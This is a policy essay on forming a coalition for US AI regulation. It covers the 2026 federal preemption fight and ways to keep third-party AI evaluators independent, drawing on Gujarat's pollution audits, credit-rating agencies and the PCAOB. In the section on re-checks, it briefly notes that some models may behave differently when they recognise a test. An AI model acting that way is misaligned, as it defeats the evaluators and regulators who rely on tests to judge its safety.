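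In its exit poll, NBC separately asked voters about the most important issue facing the country. In the early results listed in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, with the rest choosing healthcare, foreign policy or climate. The shares add up to 100%, so AI apparently wasn't an option, and the poll can't show where it would have ranked. A voter could easily call AI a major factor while caring more about prices. According to Minuto Uno's *NBC News Exit Poll de las elecciones en Estados Unidos*, 43% said they voted partly to oppose Trump.

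NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about human extinction would give the same answer. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so for many of them the issue did not decide their vote.

The evidence of support for regulation is stronger. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (cited in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Most voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do more harm than good, though reports of the share differ (57% in Minuto Uno, two-thirds in NDTV Profit).

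Campaigners can use these numbers to persuade a nervous legislator, but they shouldn't count these voters as members of an organization. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the Democrats' voters as united against Trump but split over which issues matter most. Some of them may lose interest in AI before Congress votes on an audit bill. A union or parents' group can keep calling a legislator's office after that happens.

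### How broad should the alliance be?

*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) begins its argument for a broad coalition with a dispute among people who already favour regulation.

 

Some of these people fear catastrophe from future AI, and others work on present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. The second group often regards talk of extinction as hype that distracts from what companies are doing now, while the first often treats present harms as trivial by comparison. Arnold and Toner thought that this feud helped technology lobbyists, who opposed both groups' proposals. They listed policies that each side could support for its own reasons:

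- more AI expertise in government
- better methods of measuring what AI systems can do
- independent audits, with a public body to oversee the auditors
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, and disclosure by developers
- clear liability for harm

None of these requires anyone to change their mind about extinction risk. An audit can check whether an AI system discriminates and whether it helps with cyberattacks, though checking for both will cost more. The list also remains relevant. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

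Leicht is more worried about the harm alliances can do. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he warns the safety movement against "poisoned wins". His examples include joining environmentalists against data centres and joining established industries against changes to the labour market. If such a campaign produces an unpopular law, opponents can blame the safety movement for years. He also thought the movement had become linked to Democrats closely enough to suffer Republican retaliation, but not closely enough for Democrats to make it a priority.

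Part of that argument now looks dated. Leicht advised against spending political capital on state laws, but lawyers at DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, think the main federal proposal of June 2026 drew on frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Democrats also now have a reason to care about AI. But Leicht's warning about partisanship has become more relevant, because a campaign that relied on Democratic anger at technology companies would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

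Sceptics of AI regulation also object that each new partner is likely to ask for another clause, until a narrow rule for a few developers becomes a general restriction on AI. This risk is real, and it is greatest when partners trade support for each other's demands without asking whether they are justified.

### How preemption split the coalition

In July 2025 a broad alliance helped defeat the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its members could oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what a federal law should contain. They had to consider that question in June 2026, when Trahan and Obernolte published a draft called the Great American AI Act.

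The draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The sponsors revised the plan twice:

| Version | State laws it would override | Response |
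|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws on how companies develop AI models | Unions and consumer groups opposed it; software trade groups supported it |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers covering risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Some critics endorsed it; others asked for more changes |
| Trahan's November outline | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Obernolte had not signed on |

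Someone who mainly fears catastrophe might accept the June draft's trade of national audits for a temporary limit on the states. A union or parents' group would gain little from those audits and could lose its best chance of winning new laws. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the draft a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a letter signed by groups including the service workers' union SEIU and the Center for Biological Diversity.

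The draft expressly preserved state laws on how people use AI, along with general laws on matters such as civil rights and privacy, so Demand Progress exaggerated when it said the draft would ban states from regulating AI. In a more careful objection quoted by Broadband Breakfast, 203 state legislators from 42 states said they expected technology companies to use the clause in court against other state laws.

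Some safety campaigners rejected the draft too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that Leicht describes as connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the advertisements ignored its safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He thinks the group was betting on better terms later and could not accept a compromise without losing the allies who had helped defeat the moratorium. He accepts that the bet was reasonable, but worries that the next politician who considers a compromise on AI safety will remember what happened to Trahan.

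So far the terms have improved. Trahan's office says on Capitol Releases that the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation also acknowledged progress in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), but still objected that developers would judge for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. Trahan's November outline then met the main demand of the draft's opponents.

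This doesn't prove that rejecting the draft was right. The summer's AI incidents and the Democrats' election victory also strengthened the opponents' position, and nobody could have relied on either in June. The bill may also have lost its Republican co-author because of the improvement. If the bill fails for lack of Republican votes, Leicht will have a good case that the coalition turned down a law in favor of a better text that could not pass. If it passes, or the threat of it produces another strict law, the groups that held out will have been right.

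### Agree on how to work together before a bill appears

The coalition's first decision is whether to form one organisation or several. A single organisation can settle disputes privately and make one clear request. Leicht prefers several, because a conservative legislator may not want help from a group with Democratic donors, and because opponents can attack a single safety organisation more easily. Public First Action has partly taken this approach with a $15 million project aimed at Republicans and conservatives, reported in July in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). American law requires some separation anyway, because charities may not take part in election campaigns.

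An alliance this varied would probably work better as several organisations with a small joint committee. Each needs its own leaders and the freedom to disagree. If they all have the same donors and policies under different names, legislators will soon notice, as Leicht warned when some safety advocates began to call their work "AI security".

The partners should then agree on a short minimum demand that all of them can defend. Incident reporting and independent audits of the largest developers are good candidates, because unions, business users and security conservatives can each find a use for them. The partners also need to agree on preemption, the issue most likely to split them. They could accept a federal law that overrides weaker state rules but oppose one that overrides stricter rules. Some will want an exception for a federal law much stricter than anything the states have passed,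 and it is easier to argue about that before a draft bill appears.

Each partner can campaign for anything else under its own name. A parents' group does not have to support chip controls, and a security group does not have to oppose data centres. It would also help if partners promised to warn each other before endorsing or attacking a bill. They could still disagree about a compromise, but legislators would learn of the split before it became public.

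The best speaker depends on the claim. A hospital manager can explain an uninsured loss, and an evaluator can explain which tests are feasible. A retired general may reach Republicans who would ignore the other two. Developers should give evidence about costs, but they shouldn't be the public face of the campaign, because opponents would then call the bill regulatory capture. Speakers shouldn't claim to fear a catastrophe merely because the coalition's donors do.

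Finally, the coalition has to decide what to disclose about its funding. Super PACs must report their donors, but many of the non-profits that work with them don't have to. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money did not go to elections. This condition has limited effect, because if a non-profit has $20 million for research and advertising about policy, its other donors can give to the super PAC instead.

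Anthropic's funding did not guarantee agreement with the company. Its draft bill would have preempted state laws, while a group connected to Public First was campaigning against preemption. But voters cannot judge a group's independence unless they know who funds it. Before running its first advertisement, each organisation should publish the names of its large donors, the amounts they gave and any conditions attached. It should also cap how much of its budget can come from any one developer, so that it can afford to oppose that developer's bill.

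## Design the rules so that their supporters cannot weaken them

The allies who help pass a good law can also make it much less effective. Auditors may soften their findings to keep a client. Firms that sell compliance services may defend paperwork that prevents no harm, because they charge for completing it. Insurers may back a safety bill in exchange for a cap on damages, and large developers may help write a standard that only they can meet.

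The check for regulatory capture will catch some of these allies early. Others will help during the campaign but weaken the rules later, when they have an income to protect. Campaigners have the most influence over these allies before the bill passes, while the allies still want something from it, so the first version of the law should include protections against them. Some of the best evidence about which protections work comes from pollution audits in India.

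### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The scheme had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The state certified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to measure the pollution, which suggests that some auditors skipped measurements.

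In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for two years.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
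|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings, without warning to the plant |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

Engineering colleges did the re-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The reforms made such false reports 80% less likely. The gap was especially wide for particulates. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the limit, but standard audits caught only 7%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so better results did not depend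 on finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. But the paper itself found no statistically significant fall in air pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, unless pollution was many times the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit.

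Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four reforms, though reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and re-checks, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now picks the auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any say.

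The blog gulzar05 (2015) calls the comparison a straw man, because nobody should expect honest reports from auditors whom the plants choose and pay. That complaint about the old system in Gujarat is fair, but much AI evaluation still works similarly.

### How far the result carries over to AI

AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and narrowed its work to fit, but then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted,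 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A central fund would not have given SecureBio more time.

Random assignment also works less well in a small market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Suppose the United States had six very large developers and three licensed verifiers. Each verifier would work for two developers a year and could expect to work for all six within a few years. A developer could no longer choose a lenient verifier, but it could still offer the verifier's staff jobs or give the firm other business. Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator, already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

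Re-checks are the hardest part to copy because two competent evaluators may disagree about an AI model, whereas two laboratories that test the same waste water should get similar answers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A regulator that paid evaluators a bonus for matching a second evaluator's findings would give them a reason to report whatever they expected the other to find.

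Re-checks could still show whether an auditor ran the tests it described, and whether a saved copy of the model gives similar results. The 80% fall in false reports is therefore a poor guide to what re-checks would achieve in AI. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that certification and rotation are weak protections when the client can still choose, pay and dismiss its auditor.

### Rating agencies and the accounting regulator

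Credit-rating agencies had the guaranteed market that AI auditors want. American financial rules had long steered banks, insurers and other investors towards securities with good ratings from recognised agencies, and since the 1970s issuers have usually paid for the ratings of their own securities. A bank with a new mortgage security could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the securities that received that grade in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

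The way the rating agencies earned their fees was only part of the problem, because they also relied on bad forecasts of house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed most where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for Al Franken's amendment, a remedy close to Gujarat's. It would have created a board to assign a rating agency to each new structured security, the type that included the failed mortgage products. The rating agencies opposed it. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never introduced the system.

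The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave accounting a stronger remedy in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through fees, so it does not rely on audit firms for money. Only two of its five members may be accountants. The Act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its independent directors, but the company still pays the auditor. American accounting therefore has the re-checks that Gujarat introduced, but not Gujarat's random assignment of auditors or its central fund.

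The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has a mixed record. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits examined, and in 2024 the figure was 39%. Inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits, so the typical audit is probably better. There is reasonable evidence that inspection helps. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that foreign auditors were more willing to warn of a client's possible failure if their countries admitted the board's inspectors.

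The regulated firms also tried to evade or weaken the board's oversight. KPMG, one of the four largest, hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. In 2011 the board asked whether companies should have to change audit firms periodically. Companies and the large audit firms objected, the House voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea. Auditors who had defended the audit requirement thus helped defeat a measure meant to make them more independent.

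Brundage and colleagues would let their "auditor of auditors" revoke an AI auditor's accreditation, and would give government the final say over the body's standards. Such a body should keep its inspection lists secret and publish what it finds, whereas the PCAOB must by law withhold its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes them within a year. The main difficulty would be staffing, because the new body would have to recruit from the few hundred people who specialise in outside assessment of frontier AI safety.

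### Pay evaluators from a pool and give them a right to access

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for pooled payment. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $50 million for a company that spent $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Industry and civil society would advise the non-profit.

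Whoever controls such a fund has power over every evaluator who needs its money. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, bring the founders together. A company that disliked the evaluators' findings could then threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent that, though sceptics of regulation would reasonably call it a tax. Evaluators on good terms with developers might prefer to keep their existing contracts.

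Anthropic has endorsed a version in which companies and governments pool the money, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But its draft bill would have let developers pay evaluators directly. Campaigners could ask the company to add pooled funding to the bill.

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any single payment model, because there is so little evidence. They suggest that insurers could pay, since insurers want accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer that excludes catastrophes from its policies has no financial reason to pay anyone to look for them.

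Evaluators paid from a pool also need a legal right to access models. A law could require developers to give them 20 business days with a finished model, and longer if the developer changed the model during the test. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. A longer period would delay releases, which matters most to a company racing a rival, so developers will probably resist it unless the rule binds their competitors too.

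Evaluators also need to talk freely to a developer's employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Employees could use the same channel.

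### Let evaluators publish and let others check them

METR (2026) studied risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It kept editorial control, meaning that it decided what the report concluded, but let each company approve which of its confidential evidence the public report could disclose. Requiring approval protects trade secrets and withholds information that could help attackers. It also lets a company hide the evidence behind an embarrassing conclusion, so readers have to take that conclusion on trust.

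A better rule would let developers correct factual errors and ask for redactions, and have a regulator decide disputes. Developers would probably object that officials might leak their secrets or misjudge what is dangerous to publish. The regulator should still see the full report, so that redactions don't keep information from the people who can act on it.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge their work. But publication alone may change little. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer who fears extinction from superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. A company could cite an evaluation as proof of its caution while ignoring the findings. The law could prevent this by requiring the company to publish,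 within a fixed time, what it will change or why it disagrees.

In the September letter, researchers and evaluators asked developers to admit several groups on equal terms. If each group has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous flaw, two working independently have an 84% chance. The gain is smaller if both use the same methods. A second group also makes it harder for a developer to rely on a lenient report, because the stricter group may contradict it.

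The drawbacks are extra staff time and more people who could leak or steal a model. Developers can also point out, as the Frontier Model Forum (2025) does, that their own teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessment cannot replace internal safety work. That is a good reason to keep internal teams, but it doesn't show that one outside evaluator is enough.

At least one of the groups should be able to survive without the developer's goodwill. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research says that losing official relationships with developers would set the organisation back but not threaten its existence.

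### Accredit evaluators without creating a closed shop

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the wider business of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Accreditation would help a regulator exclude incompetent evaluators and those with serious conflicts of interest. Badly chosen requirements can keep out new firms and weaken the audits themselves. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports the institute's warning that rigid definitions of competence may miss some risks and go out of date as AI changes.

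Conflict-of-interest rules can make the shortage of evaluators worse. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Banning all past connections would exclude many of the best candidates. A ban on owning shares in the client and on job offers during an audit would exclude far fewer, and a public register could list older ties.

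A shortage of evaluators would hurt developers too. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the newsletter writer amuse asks readers to imagine that only three firms can inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. New builders might run out of money while they waited. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having the government review the market every year. Legislators could also pause a developer's deadline when no accredited evaluator is free, but only if a government team examines the model instead. Otherwise developers might benefit from keeping evaluators scarce.

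Representative Josh Gottheimer would require government review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits alone are not enough. Government reviewers would have no clients to please, but the reviewing agency would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a president could order it to favour or punish a developer.

### Set review dates for duties and expiry dates for favours

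A compliance industry has little reason to report that part of its work is useless. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Legislators can apply a similar idea to the audit requirements themselves. Every three years, analysts who earn nothing from audits could look for checks that have never uncovered a problem or changed a developer's behaviour. A check that finds nothing may still deter carelessness, so the regulator could first drop it for a random sample of developers and see whether standards slip. With only a handful of developers, this trial would give weak evidence, so the final decision would still need judgement.

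Auditors would probably resist losing paid work, while sceptics of regulation would welcome the review and might ask for more, such as having the whole law expire unless Congress renews it. The Senate's 60-vote threshold, which normally protects a law from repeal, would then help the law's opponents, who could end a useful rule just by blocking its renewal. A review that obliges the regulator to publish its findings and propose changes carries less risk.

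Favours to allies, such as a damages cap for developers or legal immunity for verifiers, should expire unless the beneficiaries can show that the public still needs them. A damages cap, like the public backstop that insurers want, leaves the developer with less to lose from an accident.

A favour to industry can outlast its expiry date. In 1957 Congress capped liability for nuclear accidents, partly because private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The law was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until 2065. The nuclear industry had a concentrated interest in renewal, while future victims could not know who they were. Legislators could set conditions in advance, such as a cap that rises automatically as private insurers become willing to cover more.

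### Give public-interest groups a seat

All these remedies rely on a regulator that wants to enforce them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite asked who would notice if the regulator stopped enforcing them. They argued that regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating, because an inspector who knows a company well can agree on a sensible fix without going to court. But cooperation requires repeated contact, which also makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator.

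Their answer was to bring in a third party, a system they called tripartism. A public-interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, would get three things:

- access to all the information that the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate
- the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law

The group could then see a bad deal, object to it and sue the company if the regulator would not. These powers go well beyond an advisory role. The VET AI Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have put consumer and public safety groups on a 15-member committee to recommend criteria for accrediting AI auditors, according to FedScoop's *Senate legislation to establish third-party AI audit guidelines is now bipartisan*. Its members could have influenced who became an auditor, but their seats would not have let them challenge a weak settlement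 with a developer.

Companies might capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the seat should therefore be contestable, meaning that rival groups could compete for it. If the group in the seat grew too friendly with a company, a rival could expose it and ask to replace it. Suppose that breaking a rule would save a developer $5 million, and that winning over the regulator or any one group would cost $1 million. The developer would profit from capturing the regulator and the group in the seat for $2 million. If five other groups were ready to take the seat, the developer might have to win them over too, and the total cost of $7 million would exceed the savings.

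This reply depends on the rivals being independent of one another. If the same donor funds all six groups, that donor might be able to sway them all. AI policy has few large donors, some with money in AI companies, so groups competing for the seat should have to disclose their funding and show that they have different backers. Voters and legislators also need to be able to see when a group loses the seat and why.

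A group may also care more about punishing companies than about safety, or may use its power to sue to delay every new model. Developers would oppose tripartism for this reason, and sceptics of regulation would see it as another version of what Dean Ball describes, a powerful interest group turning a safety agency to its own ends. A judge could dismiss weak cases early and make a group pay the costs of reckless ones. The law could also allow lawsuits only over breaches of specific duties, such as admitting an evaluator or reporting an incident, and leave decisions about halting a model to public officials.

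Full access to information is harder to justify for AI than for most industries, because evaluators' reports may describe ways to steal a model or use it to make a weapon. One or two representatives with security clearance could read the complete reports and tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. METR has already done this for one company's safety document. The representatives could not share everything with their members, so members would find it harder to judge the representatives' work. If the seat had a fixed term and other groups could then compete for it, someone else would at least have a chance to read the same files.
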